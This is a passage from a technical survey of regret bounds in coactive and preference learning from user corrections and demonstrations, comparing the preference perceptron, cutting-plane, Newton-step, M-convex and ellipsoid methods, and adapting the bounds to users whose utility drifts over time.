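*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) studies an even weaker assumption, that the user returns something at least as good as what the system offered. A driver can satisfy it by following the suggested route even when a better one exists, so the system learns nothing from that choice. Learning is therefore impossible if the system offers only one option.

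Their solution is to offer a list of H options, where H is at least 2. The user must return something at least as good as the best option on the list. The system includes its own best guess and fills the other H − 1 places at random from the A options available. The best option lands among the random ones in a fraction (H − 1)/A of the rounds, and the user must then return it or something equally good. For d attributes, this gives an expected cumulative regret of order

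(A/(H − 1)) · d log T

A second version removes the dependence on T but replaces d log T with a quantity exponential in d log d. Regret is measured only on the system's own guess, so the random options don't need to be good. With 1,000 possible routes and a list of 11, the first factor is 100. For a system that writes text, A is the number of possible texts, which makes the bound useless.

Gollapudi and colleagues also show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. In their example, the user has one secret favourite, worth 0.8, among a number of options that grows exponentially with d. A well-known alternative is worth 0.2, and everything else is worth at most 0.08. The user returns the well-known option unless the favourite is on the list. The user thereby keeps the promise but gives no clue to the favourite, so the system loses at least 0.6 per round until it finds the favourite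 by luck. The expected total loss is exponential in d, even if the lists are exponentially long. In terms of the line, this user stops improving outputs at a gap of 0.6.

The method is also less robust to wrong corrections than the preference perceptron. It keeps only the weight vectors that agree with every correction so far, so one wrong correction can rule out w* permanently. In the preference perceptron, a wrong correction moves the weights by at most 2R, and later corrections can undo that change.

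### Sparse, costly and strategic corrections

Few people will correct every output. If the system asks for corrections in a random fraction p of rounds, the proof of Theorem 1 still works with small changes. The weights grow only in the pT rounds with a correction, and those rounds are a random sample of all rounds. With no slack, the expected average regret is at most 2R‖w*‖/(α√(pT)). In the recommender with α = 0.5 and p = 0.1, guaranteeing an expected average regret of at most 1 still takes 6,400 corrections on average, spread over 64,000 rounds.

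*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) gives the same rate for a system that chooses among language models and sometimes requests a rating. With m rounds of feedback out of T, its main regret term is of order T/√m, up to factors that include the number of attributes. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) analyses learning from a random fraction of rounds when the other party adapts to the learner's past behaviour. Its result requires that nobody can predict which rounds the learner will use. The same precaution makes sense for corrections, since a user who knows those rounds in advance could correct carefully only in them.

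When users decide what to correct, the corrections they skip aren't a random sample. If a correction takes effort worth c units of utility, a sensible user makes it only when α times the gap exceeds c. Skipping it leaves a slack of up to c, so the floor can be as high as c/α. The third user in the table behaves this way, with c = 0.5.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) aim to minimize the user's effort, which they measure by edit distance, roughly the number of small changes between the system's text and the user's version. The system can observe this distance, but not the user's utility. However, an output that the user leaves alone has an edit distance of zero, whether it was excellent or the user missed a serious error.

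The theory also requires that, for any output, the user produces the best response with probability at least γ. If such a user never makes an output worse, their corrections are α-informative in expectation, with α = γ. The theory also assumes a particular balance between edits in opposite directions, under which users tend to edit towards responses that are more likely under the best policy.

A user might also distort corrections on purpose, for example by exaggerating a change to move the weights faster. The definition of slack covers such corrections but doesn't limit how much slack they create. In an extreme case from Sakaue and colleagues, the user always shows the same uninformative choice, and regret against the best option grows in proportion to T.

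### Estimating α and slack from an audit

An evaluator can estimate both numbers by drawing a random sample of rounds and getting independent judgments of the system's output, the user's correction, and the best available output in each round. The sample has to include outputs that users accepted unchanged, because these are one of the main sources of slack.

The gap in a round already gives its regret, so the bound adds nothing for the audited rounds. α and the slack are useful for predicting regret in later rounds, when the outputs will be better and the gaps smaller. The evaluator should therefore look at how the gain changes with the gap. Suppose an audit with equal numbers of rounds at four gap sizes finds the following.

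| Gap before correction | Average gain | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.8 | 48% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 30% |

The averages lie on the line with α = 0.5 and slack ξ = 0.2, so the regret floor is 0.4. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 45%, which wrongly suggests α = 0.45, no slack, and regret that eventually vanishes. The slack is harder to detect when gaps are large, and large gaps are most common in early rounds, so an evaluator needs many rounds in which the output was already good.

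The best available output is the hardest of the three to judge. Tucker and colleagues used the best candidate they had generated and noted that this inflates α, because a better response probably exists. If a user gains 1 unit out of a possible 4, α is 0.25, but an auditor who finds only 2 of those 4 units will estimate it at 0.5.

The judgments must also come from people who don't share the user's blind spots. An auditor who forgets community well-being would find no slack in the corrections of the user who always forgets it.

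For convex losses, the evaluator should average the slack over similar rounds before clipping it. If the slack in each round is equally likely to be 1 or −1, clipping each value first gives an average of 0.5, although the expected slack is zero.

Small audits leave a wide margin of error. If slack varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 1 and α is known to be 0.5, a sample of 100 rounds estimates the floor to within about 0.4 at 95% confidence. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 takes about 1,500 rounds.

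## How the number of corrections grows with the number of things the user values

Without slack, the preference perceptron's average regret is at most 2R‖w*‖/(α√T). The number of attributes, d, doesn't appear in this bound, but R and ‖w*‖ are both lengths of vectors with d entries. If every attribute can be as large as 1 and every weight is 1, both lengths are √d and their product is d.

A larger product doesn't always mean more corrections, because the utility at stake in a round can grow too. Suppose every output has d attributes between 0 and 1, each with weight 1. Utility then ranges from 0 to d, and with α = 1 the bound is 2d/√T. After 400 rounds, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 10% of that range, whether d is 4 or 4,000.

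The number of rounds does grow with d if each request involves only one attribute. Suppose the system answers +1 or −1, and the answer affects a single attribute that varies from request to request. Then R = 1, ‖w*‖ = √d, and the loss in any round is at most 2. The bound reaches 10% of that maximum after 100d rounds, which is 400 rounds for 4 attributes and 400,000 for 4,000. An assistant that books flights one day and edits letters the next is closer to this case, since it can learn little about flights from corrections to letters.

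In this example, the preference perceptron learns much faster than its bound implies. One correction per attribute is enough to give its weight the right sign, so the user loses at most 2d in total. The bound on the total is 2√(dT), which equals 2d when T = d and keeps growing with T. A guarantee that makes use of d being fixed can therefore be much tighter over many rounds.

### Many measured attributes, few that matter

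A designer who doesn't know what users value may decide to measure a great many attributes. Each one can make R larger, even if the user gives it no weight. Shivaswamy and Joachims describe an exponentiated version of the preference perceptron that suits this situation. Every weight starts at 1/d. After a correction, the algorithm multiplies each weight by

exp(η · (the attribute's value in the correction − its value in the output))

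and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The step size is η = 1/(2S√T), where S is the largest size that any single attribute can have.

If the user's weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the leading term of the bound on average regret is 2S ln d/(α√T). The slack term is the same as before. Adding attributes doesn't change S, so the bound grows only with the logarithm of their number. The logarithm appears because the proof measures the distance between the current weights and w* using relative entropy, a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. The relative entropy between any w* and equal weights is at most ln d.

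The table compares the two algorithms for attributes of size at most 1, when the user gives a weight of 1 to some of them and 0 to the rest. The last two columns give the numerator of each bound, and the denominator is always α√T.

| Attributes measured | Attributes valued | Preference perceptron | Exponentiated version (leading term) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 126 | 55 |
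| 1,000,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 13,816 |

The number of rounds needed for a given average regret grows with the square of these figures. With a million attributes of which four matter, the exponentiated version's guarantee requires about 1,300 times fewer rounds. With 1,000 attributes that all matter, it requires about 48 times as many. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user cares about a few things or many.

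The exponentiated version also has requirements that the preference perceptron lacks. Its step size depends on S and T, though standard techniques can remove the need to know T. Its weights can't be negative, so an attribute that some users dislike has to appear twice, once with its sign reversed. This at most doubles d, which adds at most ln 2 to the logarithm.

### A faster rate for curved losses

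Another variant by Shivaswamy and Joachims, the second-order preference perceptron, keeps a record of the directions in which past corrections have moved the weights. The record is a d × d matrix A_t, and the update is

A_t = A_{t−1} + γΔ_tΔ_tᵀ, followed by a step of A_t⁻¹Δ_t

where Δ_t is again the correction's features minus the output's and γ is a constant. If users have already raised engagement and lowered revenue many times, another correction of that kind barely changes the weights. An attribute that no correction has touched gets a much larger step. After each step, the algorithm moves the weights back into a bounded set if they have left it.

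The guarantee applies to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, as the squared gap does. If there is no slack, the average loss above the minimum is of order d ln T/(αT). Reducing ln T/T to a tenth of its value at 1,000 rounds takes about 14 times as many rounds, whereas reducing 1/√T to a tenth takes 100 times as many.

In return, the bound grows in proportion to d rather than ln d, and more computation is needed. Moving the weights back into the set takes on the order of d³ operations, or about a billion for 1,000 attributes. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary regret, which is proportional to the gap and has no curvature.

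### Users who always show the best output

Fast rates are also possible for ordinary regret if the feedback is good enough. In online inverse linear optimization, also called contextual recommendation, the user returns the best available output in every round, which makes it coactive learning with α = 1 and no slack.

Sometimes one such correction is enough. In the content recommender, the limit on the sum of squares gives the feasible states a curved boundary. The best state on that boundary has attributes in the same proportions as the user's weights. A user who returns (5, 5, 5, 5) therefore shows that the four weights are equal. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, point out that curved option sets make the problem trivial in this way.

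The difficult option sets have corners or consist of separate items. Someone who picks three films out of ten would pick the same three under a wide range of weights, so the choice narrows down the weights without determining them.

Bärmann and colleagues applied online gradient descent to this problem and obtained a cumulative regret of order √T. Besbes and colleagues and Gollapudi and colleagues later replaced √T with a logarithm by keeping track of every weight vector that could still be correct. Sakaue and colleagues explain how the method of Gollapudi and colleagues works:

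1. The system keeps a region of possible weight vectors, enlarged by a margin of 1/T, and uses its centre of gravity as w_t.
2. Each choice by the user cuts off the part of the region that is inconsistent with it.
3. Whenever the system's output costs the user at least 1/T, the cut removes at least a fixed fraction of the region's volume.
4. The margin keeps the region from becoming smaller than a ball of radius 1/T. Its volume can therefore shrink by a factor of at most about T^d, which allows only on the order of d ln T such cuts.

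The remaining rounds each add less than 1/T to the regret, so together they add less than 1, and the cumulative regret is of order d ln T. The earlier bound by Besbes and colleagues, who used a different centre, was of order d⁴ ln T. For ten attributes, d⁴ is a thousand times d.

As with their lists of options, Gollapudi and colleagues can remove the dependence on T only with a bound that is exponential in d ln d. Ignoring constants, that bound is 10 billion for ten attributes. The other bound, d ln T, would be that large only if ln T were a billion.

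The main drawback of these methods is that the region gains a new boundary in almost every round. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the centre-of-gravity method takes at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round. With 10 attributes (d) and 1,000 rounds (T), that is roughly 100 trillion operations to process one choice.

### How the Newton step reaches the same bound

Sakaue and colleagues get a regret of order d ln T from an algorithm that needs much less computation, the online Newton step. Like the second-order preference perceptron, it summarises the past in a d × d matrix. Each update takes on the order of d² operations, plus those needed to move the weights back into the allowed set, which are of order d³ if that set is a ball. The computation per update does not grow with the number of rounds.

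The analysis follows one quantity per round:

z_t = w*·Δ_t − w_t·Δ_t

As before, w*·Δ_t is the utility gained from the user's choice, and −w_t·Δ_t is the margin by which the system wrongly scored its own output above that choice. Neither term can be negative, so z_t is at least the regret of the round. Let B be the largest possible value of z_t.

Instead of the linear loss from the earlier reduction, the system uses a loss with a quadratic term. For a candidate weight vector w, it is

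−η(w − w_t)·Δ_t + η²((w − w_t)·Δ_t)²

This loss is 0 at w = w_t and −ηz_t + η²z_t² at w = w*. For losses of this form, the Newton step guarantees that its total loss exceeds the total loss of any fixed w by at most C·d ln T, where C is a constant. Taking w = w* gives

η·Σz_t − η²·Σz_t² ≤ C·d ln T

Since z_t lies between 0 and B, z_t² is at most B·z_t. With η = 1/(5B), the quadratic sum is therefore at most a fifth of the linear one, which leaves

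Σz_t ≤ (25/4)·B·C·d ln T

The cumulative regret is no larger than this. The improvement over √T comes from the inequality z_t² ≤ B·z_t. In the bound for gradient descent, every round can add the same amount of error however well the system did, but here a round with a small z_t adds almost nothing.

The proof uses the user's optimality only to ensure that w*·Δ_t isn't negative, which is true for any correction that is no worse than the output. For such corrections, the total improvement is of order B·d ln T. If every correction is also strictly α-informative, then by the definition of α the cumulative regret is of order B·d ln T/α. The logarithmic rate therefore extends to ordinary coactive learning as long as there is no slack.

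Over a short period, the older √T bound can be smaller than the logarithmic one. Ignoring constants, √T stays below d ln(T/d) until about round 3,400 for d = 10 attributes and round 810,000 for d = 100, so the older bound is smaller for a person who makes fifty corrections.

No algorithm can avoid a total loss of order d. Sakaue and colleagues prove this with a construction like the one behind the 1/√T lower bound for coactive learning. Each round tests a new attribute, so the system can only guess, and it loses B/4 on average. There are d attributes, so this continues for d rounds and the expected total loss is Bd/4. The upper bound of order d ln T is therefore within a factor of ln T of the best possible.

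### When only the order of the weights matters

Oki and Sakaue remove the factor of ln T for a class of option sets called M-convex. Options in these sets consist of whole units, and exchanging one unit at a time can turn one option into another. Examples include choosing m items out of d, and dividing a fixed number of slots on a page among d kinds of content with a limit on each kind.

For M-convex sets, an option is the best available exactly when no exchange of a single unit would improve it. Suppose a user picks films A, B and C from a list of five, and each film counts as its own attribute. The user chose not to swap any of the three for D or E, so this choice reveals six comparisons. The best option depends only on the order of the attributes' weights, not their size.

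A simple algorithm records every comparison and uses any weights that agree with all of them. Each time its output differs from the user's choice, it learns the order of at least one new pair. With d attributes there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the algorithm makes at most six mistakes on a page with four kinds of content, however many rounds follow. For 10 attributes the limit is 45, and for 100 it is 4,950.

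The number of mistakes falls further if the system chooses its weights more carefully. Oki and Sakaue consider all weight vectors with entries between 0 and 1 that agree with the known comparisons, and use the centre of gravity of this region. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any cut that removes the centre of gravity removes at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. The d! possible orders divide the starting cube into d! equal pieces. At least one piece always remains, so the number of mistakes is at most

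ln(d!)/ln(e/(e − 1))

This is about 33 corrections for 10 attributes and 793 for 100, and it grows in proportion to d ln d for d attributes. The centre of gravity is hard to compute exactly, but a randomised algorithm can approximate it in polynomial time. The simple algorithm only has to sort the attributes into an order that fits the known comparisons.

The lower bound of order d also holds for M-convex sets, so the upper bound for these sets can improve by at most a factor of ln d. Oki and Sakaue leave open whether a bound independent of T and polynomial in d exists for all option sets.

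### When the user sometimes chooses badly

Both lines of work cover imperfect users, but they measure imperfection differently. Sakaue and colleagues add up the utility the user's choices lose compared with the best output. In the notation of coactive learning, this sum is the total slack at α = 1, which we write as Ξ.

When the user's choice is worse than the system's output, z_t can be negative, and the inequality z_t² ≤ B·z_t fails. Sakaue and colleagues replace it with one that adds 2B times the utility the user lost in that round. They combine this with MetaGrad, an algorithm that runs the Newton step with about ln T different step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to the ones that have worked better. The resulting bound is of order

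d ln T + √(Ξ · d ln T)

treating B as a constant. The system doesn't need to know Ξ in advance. For a user who makes no mistakes, the second term is zero.

This bound compares the system with the user's own choices rather than with the best outputs. Suppose a user loses 0.05 per round and there are 10 attributes. After 10,000 rounds, Ξ is 500 and the bound is about 307, or 0.03 per round, leaving out constants. After a million rounds, it is about 0.003 per round, so the system becomes about as good as the user. Comparing the system with the best outputs adds Ξ to the bound, which is another 0.05 per round and doesn't shrink. Slack creates the same floor in the preference perceptron's bound.

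Oki and Sakaue instead count the rounds in which the user's choice isn't the best one. If there are C such rounds, the bound for M-convex sets is of order (C + 1)·d ln d.

Their algorithm draws an arrow from attribute i to attribute j whenever a choice implies that i has the larger weight. If all the choices are correct and no two weights are equal, the arrows cannot form a loop. When a loop appears, at least one choice since the last restart must have been wrong, so the algorithm discards all its comparisons and starts again. Each restart requires at least one new error, so there are at most C restarts and C + 1 periods of learning. A wrong choice that never creates a loop doesn't force a restart, and the limit on mistakes within a period still holds. As before, a mistake means the output differed from the user's choice. Using the best output as the benchmark instead adds at most a term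 of order C.

With 10 attributes, 5 wrong choices by the user raise the limit from about 33 mistakes to about 198, which is still a useful guarantee over thousands of rounds. But if the user errs in 1% of rounds, C grows in proportion to T, and the bound allows a mistake in about a third of all rounds.

Counting rounds also gives a trivial error the same weight as a serious one. A user who loses 0.001 in each of 10,000 rounds has a Ξ of 10 but a C of 10,000. Ξ is therefore the better measure for users who constantly make small errors, and C is better for users who are nearly always right but occasionally choose at random.

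### Demonstrations only after large mistakes

So far the user has responded in every round, but in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a user who steps in only when the system has done noticeably badly. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. In the repeated version, a system acts for the same person in a series of tasks.

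Each task comes with a known reward, such as points for completing a parallel parking manoeuvre. The person also has preferences, unknown to the system, that apply in every task, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. If the system's behaviour is worse than the best behaviour by more than ε, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best behaviour. Otherwise the person does nothing. The tasks can come in any order, even one chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible.

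This fits the linear model because the value of a way of behaving is a weighted sum of the shares of time spent in each situation. In the basic version, d is the number of possible situations minus one. If the person's preferences depend only on certain features of a situation, d is the number of those features. The unknown weights lie between −1 and 1, and the sizes of an option's attributes sum to at most 1.

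The system keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that is certain to contain the true weights. It acts as if the centre of the ellipsoid were correct. After a mistake, the demonstration must score higher under the true weights than the system's behaviour does, but it didn't under the weights at the centre. This rules out half of the ellipsoid. The system then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues from its centre.

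The bound follows from three facts about volume.

- The starting ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, which just encloses all the allowed weights.
- Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). For 10 attributes this removes at least 4.4% of the volume, and for 100 attributes at least 0.5%.
- The volume never falls below that of a ball of radius ε/4. A mistake means that the demonstration was better by more than ε, and changing every weight by less than ε/2 can't reverse so large a difference. Weight vectors that close to the truth therefore always survive.

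Let M be the number of mistakes. Comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible one gives M/(2(d + 1)) ≤ d ln(4√d/ε), and so

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

The factor of d² comes largely from using ellipsoids, which enclose a lot of volume that the system has already ruled out. If the system kept the exact region and used its centre of gravity, as in the algorithm for M-convex sets, each mistake would remove at least 37% of the volume. The same argument would then give at most d ln(4/ε)/0.459 mistakes, but the system would need much more computation.

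| Attributes | Tolerated loss ε | Limit with ellipsoids | Limit with the exact region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,065 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,571 | 131 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 121,000 | 804 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 168,000 | 1,306 |

Requiring ten times the accuracy raises these limits by about 40% to 60%, whereas under the preference perceptron's bound, the same improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds. The number of attributes affects the limits far more than accuracy does, and with ellipsoids, ten times as many attributes raise the limit more than a hundredfold.

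Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε) mistakes. In their construction, each task tests whether one weight lies above or below the middle of its remaining range. The system is wrong half the time, and each task halves the range. One pass through all d weights produces d/2 mistakes on average, and the process can repeat about log₂(1/ε) times. If the system could design the tasks itself, the number of demonstrations would not grow with d, because one task can test every weight at once.

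A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't limit regret, because losses below ε don't count as mistakes. With ε = 0.1, the uncounted losses over a million tasks could total up to 100,000. Amin and colleagues say that a shortfall the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid surprising people, but regret includes unnoticed losses.

The demonstrations also have to be very informative. The basic result assumes that the person reveals how much time the best behaviour spends in each situation. If the person instead shows only one example of good behaviour after each mistake, chance events affect what the system sees, so it has to collect a batch of examples before each update. The limit then becomes of order d²/ε², up to logarithms, and halving ε roughly quadruples it. Each demonstration must also start from the point where the system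 went wrong, since one from the beginning of the task might never reach the problem.

### Utilities that are not weighted sums

Everything so far assumes that utility is a weighted sum of attributes. The preprint *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) drops this assumption. The system is given a set of candidate utility functions that includes the user's. In each round the user shows one of the best answers, as before, but the system is never told whether its own answer was also one of them.

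For a finite set of candidates, the starting point is a voting rule that Dewasurendra credits to Joshi and colleagues. Each candidate votes for the answers it rates as best, and the system gives the answer with the most weight behind it. It then sees the user's answer and updates the candidates:

- A candidate that rejects the user's answer loses all its weight.
- A candidate that accepts the user's answer but rejects the system's has its weight doubled.
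- The other candidates keep their weight.

The total weight can't grow, because the system's answer had at least as many votes as the user's. The weight of the user's true utility function never falls, and it doubles with every mistake. With a million candidates, that function starts with a millionth of the total, so the system makes fewer than 20 mistakes.

A continuous range of utilities has infinitely many candidates. Dewasurendra handles this by combining increasingly fine samples of them in a single vote. Using one finite sample and accepting any answer that is nearly the best would allow small errors that add up over time and bring back a factor of ln T. For a weighted sum of 10 attributes, with the largest possible loss scaled to 1, at most 36 rounds have a loss above 1/2, at most 47 have a loss above 1/4, and at most 58 have a loss above 1/8. Each further halving of the loss allows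 only about 11 more rounds, so the total loss stays finite.

For weighted sums with finite lists of options, this gives a cumulative regret of at most (4.6d + 2) times the largest possible loss in one round. The bound is about 48 times that loss for 10 attributes and 461 times for 100, regardless of T. It would answer the question Oki and Sakaue left open, for a system that sees the options before it chooses and doesn't have to base its choice on a single weight vector. The winning answer may not be the best under any single candidate, so the system can learn to act well without estimating what the user wants.

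The same method covers several kinds of utility that aren't weighted sums. If utility is a smooth function of a weighted sum, the bound is still proportional to d, apart from a logarithmic factor. If utility is described by a neural network of bounded size, the bound grows with the number of weights and is more than three times that number multiplied by the largest possible loss. With a million weights, a learner could therefore incur the largest possible loss in each of the first 3 million rounds without exceeding the bound.

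Computation is an even greater obstacle, because the vote may require a number of candidates that grows like T raised to a multiple of d. The vote is therefore impractical except in special cases, such as a utility with two attributes and a weight vector of known length, because the candidates then lie on a circle.

Dewasurendra tested this case on film ratings from ten MovieLens users. In each of 256 rounds, the system recommended one of ten films and saw which of the ten the user had rated highest. The system's cumulative loss averaged 3.53, compared with 7.74 for a learner that kept a single weight vector and 14.82 for the users' own top-rated films. A learner can therefore do better than the choices it learns from, which the preference perceptron can't do in the long run. But the test measured loss with a two-attribute model fitted to users' ratings, so it is evidence about the algorithm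 rather than about what people value.

If the user's answers aren't always the best, the bound gains a term proportional to Ξ. This bound compares the system with the best output, unlike the square-root bound of Sakaue and colleagues.

### The bounds compared

Unless otherwise noted, the table lists bounds on cumulative regret. Entries that give only an order of growth omit constants and the scale of the losses.

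| Method | What the user shows | Other assumptions | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | a better output | none on d | (2R‖w*‖√T + total slack)/α |
| Exponentiated version | a better output | weights nonnegative and summing to 1 | about (2S ln d · √T + total slack)/α |
| Second-order version | a better output, no slack | strongly convex loss | order d ln T/α, for total loss above the minimum |
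| Bärmann and colleagues | the best output | bounded weights and options | order √T |
| Besbes and colleagues | the best output | bounded weights and options | order d⁴ ln T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | the best output | heavy computation | order d ln T, or exponential in d ln d |
| Sakaue and colleagues, Newton step | the best output | bounded weights and options | order d ln T |
| Sakaue and colleagues, MetaGrad | outputs that lose Ξ in total | regret against the user's choices | order d ln T + √(Ξ · d ln T) |
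| Oki and Sakaue | the best output, except in C rounds | M-convex options | order (C + 1) · d ln d |
| Amin and colleagues | the best behaviour, only after a loss above ε | weights between −1 and 1 | 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes |
| Dewasurendra | the best output | very heavy computation, no single weight vector | order d |
| Any method | the best output | worst case | at least order d |

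## What happens when the user's utility changes during learning

Every bound in the table above assumes that a single weight vector w* explains all of the user's corrections. This assumption becomes hard to believe over thousands of rounds, because people change jobs and lose interest in hobbies.

### Where the proof uses a fixed utility

Let w*_t be the user's weights in round t. The definitions of regret, α and slack carry over, with each round judged by the weights the user has at the time. In the preference perceptron's proof, step 1 also carries over, because the user's utility plays no part in it. Step 2 fails. It takes w* out of the sum of improvements, and if the weights move, this leaves a remainder:

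Σw*_t·Δ_t = w*_T·w_{T+1} − Σ(w*_t − w*_{t−1})·w_t

The remainder, whose sum starts at t = 2, multiplies every move of the user's weights by w_t, which is the sum of all feature differences so far and can be as long as 2R√T. The total distance that the user's weights move is the path length:

P_T = ‖w*_2 − w*_1‖ + … + ‖w*_T − w*_{T−1}‖

Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to both terms shows that the total improvement is at most 2R√T(‖w*_T‖ + P_T). A fixed utility has P_T = 0, which gives the original bound. If the utility moves by a constant amount per round, P_T grows linearly in T, and the bound on average regret eventually rises like √T.

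The preference perceptron has this problem because it never discounts old corrections. Each correction adds a vector of length at most 2R to weights that may have grown to 2R√T, so after 10,000 rounds one correction may change the weights by only 1% of their length. In the content recommender, replacing (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) with (6.6, 6.6, 2, 2) reduced regret from 5.86 to 2.71 when the weights were (1, 1, 0, 0). If earlier corrections had built the weights up to (40, 40, 0, 0) before the user began to care about diversity and well-being, the same correction would reduce regret only to 5.16.

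### A rule that can follow the user

One remedy is to keep the weights in a bounded set of diameter D that contains every w*_t. After each correction, the system takes a step of ηΔ_t and, if this leaves the set, moves to the nearest point in it. The step size η, which had no effect on the outputs without a boundary, now determines how fast new corrections displace old ones. The convex preference perceptron of Shivaswamy and Joachims also has a boundary, but its steps shrink over time, so late corrections again count for less.

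The bound for this rule is derived from two standard results. The first is the reduction from coactive learning to online convex optimization. The second concerns dynamic regret, which compares a learner with a sequence of points u_1, …, u_T instead of one fixed point. In an example from *Lecture 19* (Wang and Amani Geshnigani, 2020), a target moves steadily from 0 to 1, and the learner's loss is its squared distance from the target. The best fixed point is 1/2, which has an average loss of 1/12 per round, so a learner can match that loss without ever following the target.

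For online gradient descent, each round satisfies

f_t(w_t) − f_t(u_t) ≤ (‖w_t − u_t‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − u_t‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2

where G is again the steepest slope of any loss. If u_t never changes, the squared distances cancel from one round to the next, leaving only the first and last. If it does change, we have to replace ‖w_{t+1} − u_t‖² with ‖w_{t+1} − u_{t+1}‖² before they cancel. This costs at most 2D‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖, because no two points in the set are further apart than D. Adding up the rounds gives

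dynamic regret ≤ D²/(2η) + DP_T/η + ηG²T/2

This result goes back to Zinkevich (2003), *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*. The fixed step size that minimizes the bound above is √(D² + 2DP_T)/(G√T), which gives G√(T(D² + 2DP_T)). *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) restates Zinkevich's theorem with 7D²/(4η) as the first term and the same other two terms.

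Now let u_t = w*_t and use the coactive loss, −w·Δ_t, for which G = 2R. As before, the system's own losses are never negative, so the total improvement is at most the dynamic regret. Dividing by αT and adding the slack gives

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σξ_t + G√(D² + 2DP_T)/(α√T)

### The cost of steady drift

If the user's weights move by v per round, P_T is about vT. Without slack, the bound levels off at

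G√(2Dv)/α

The larger constant in Zinkevich's first term doesn't affect this level, because that term vanishes as T grows.

In the recommender, G = 20. Suppose α = 0.5 and the user's weights always have length 2, so that a ball of diameter 4 contains them and the best utility stays at 20. If the user at first values only revenue and engagement and ends up valuing only diversity and well-being, the weights turn through a right angle, which takes about 3,100 rounds at v = 0.001. The table gives the bounds on average regret without slack.

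| Drift per round | Preference perceptron, 10,000 rounds | Preference perceptron, 1 million rounds | Bounded weights, 10,000 rounds | Bounded weights, 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.0001 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 4.8 | above 20 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | above 20 | above 20 | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Regret can't exceed 20, so the entries above 20 guarantee nothing. For short periods or very slow drift, the ordinary preference perceptron has the better guarantee. Over a million rounds, bounded weights limit the average loss to 3.6 at v = 0.001, or 18% of the best utility, and to 1.1 at v = 0.0001. Reducing drift by a factor of ten lowers this limit only by a factor of about 3.2.

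The level comes from the usual step-size tradeoff, except that small steps now make the system lag behind the user throughout, not just at the start. At v = 0.001, the best η is about 0.0045, so one correction moves the weights by at most 0.09.

In general, no algorithm can guarantee a loss per round of lower order than √v. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order G√(T(D² + DP_T)) for online convex optimization, and we can get a similar one for coactive learning by repeating the worst case of Shivaswamy and Joachims in blocks of L rounds. Each round tests an attribute that hasn't yet come up in the block, and the user's weights are chosen so that the system's answer is wrong. The blocks alternate between two different sets of L attributes. The system loses 2/√L in every round, and the user's weights move by √2 between blocks, so v = √2/L and the loss per round is about 1.7√v. The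 upper bound in this case is 4√v. The losses continue indefinitely because the utility keeps changing, whereas with a fixed utility they would end once every attribute had come up.

The recommender problem is much easier than this worst case. At v = 0.001, a system that uses the user's exact weights from 100 rounds ago loses only about 0.025 per round, because small errors in direction cause little loss when the feasible states have a curved boundary.

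### When the path length is unknown

The best step size depends on P_T, which nobody knows in advance. The usual choice for a fixed utility, η = D/(G√T), gives dynamic regret of at most G√T(D + P_T). At v = 0.001, the bound on average regret rises from 5.6 after 10,000 rounds to about 40 after a million.

Zhang and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called Ader. Like MetaGrad, it takes a weighted average of parallel copies with different step sizes, but the copies run gradient descent, and each step size is twice the one before. Eight copies are enough for 10,000 rounds and eleven for a million. Ader's bound has the optimal order √(T(1 + P_T)) for every path at once. Under steady drift, the bound's leading term is 1.5 times as large as with the best fixed step, which raises the levels of 3.6 and 1.1 to about 5.4 and 1.7.

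Running several copies doesn't require more work from the user, because the coactive loss is linear and one correction gives every copy the same gradient. But the system has to choose its output using the averaged weights, since otherwise its own losses could be negative and the reduction would fail.

### Abrupt changes and restarts

Some changes happen all at once, as when a user starts a new job. If the user announces the change, the system can reset its weights to zero and run the ordinary preference perceptron again. With S changes there are S + 1 periods, and the second term of the original bound grows by a factor of at most √(S + 1). In the recommender with α = 0.5, four announced changes in 10,000 rounds raise the bound from 0.8 to about 1.8.

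A restart also discards what the system has learned about preferences that haven't changed. If a user stops caring about one attribute out of a hundred, the path length increases only by the size of that attribute's weight, but after a restart the system has to relearn the other 99 weights too. Restarts are therefore suited to a few large changes, and bounded weights to small ones.

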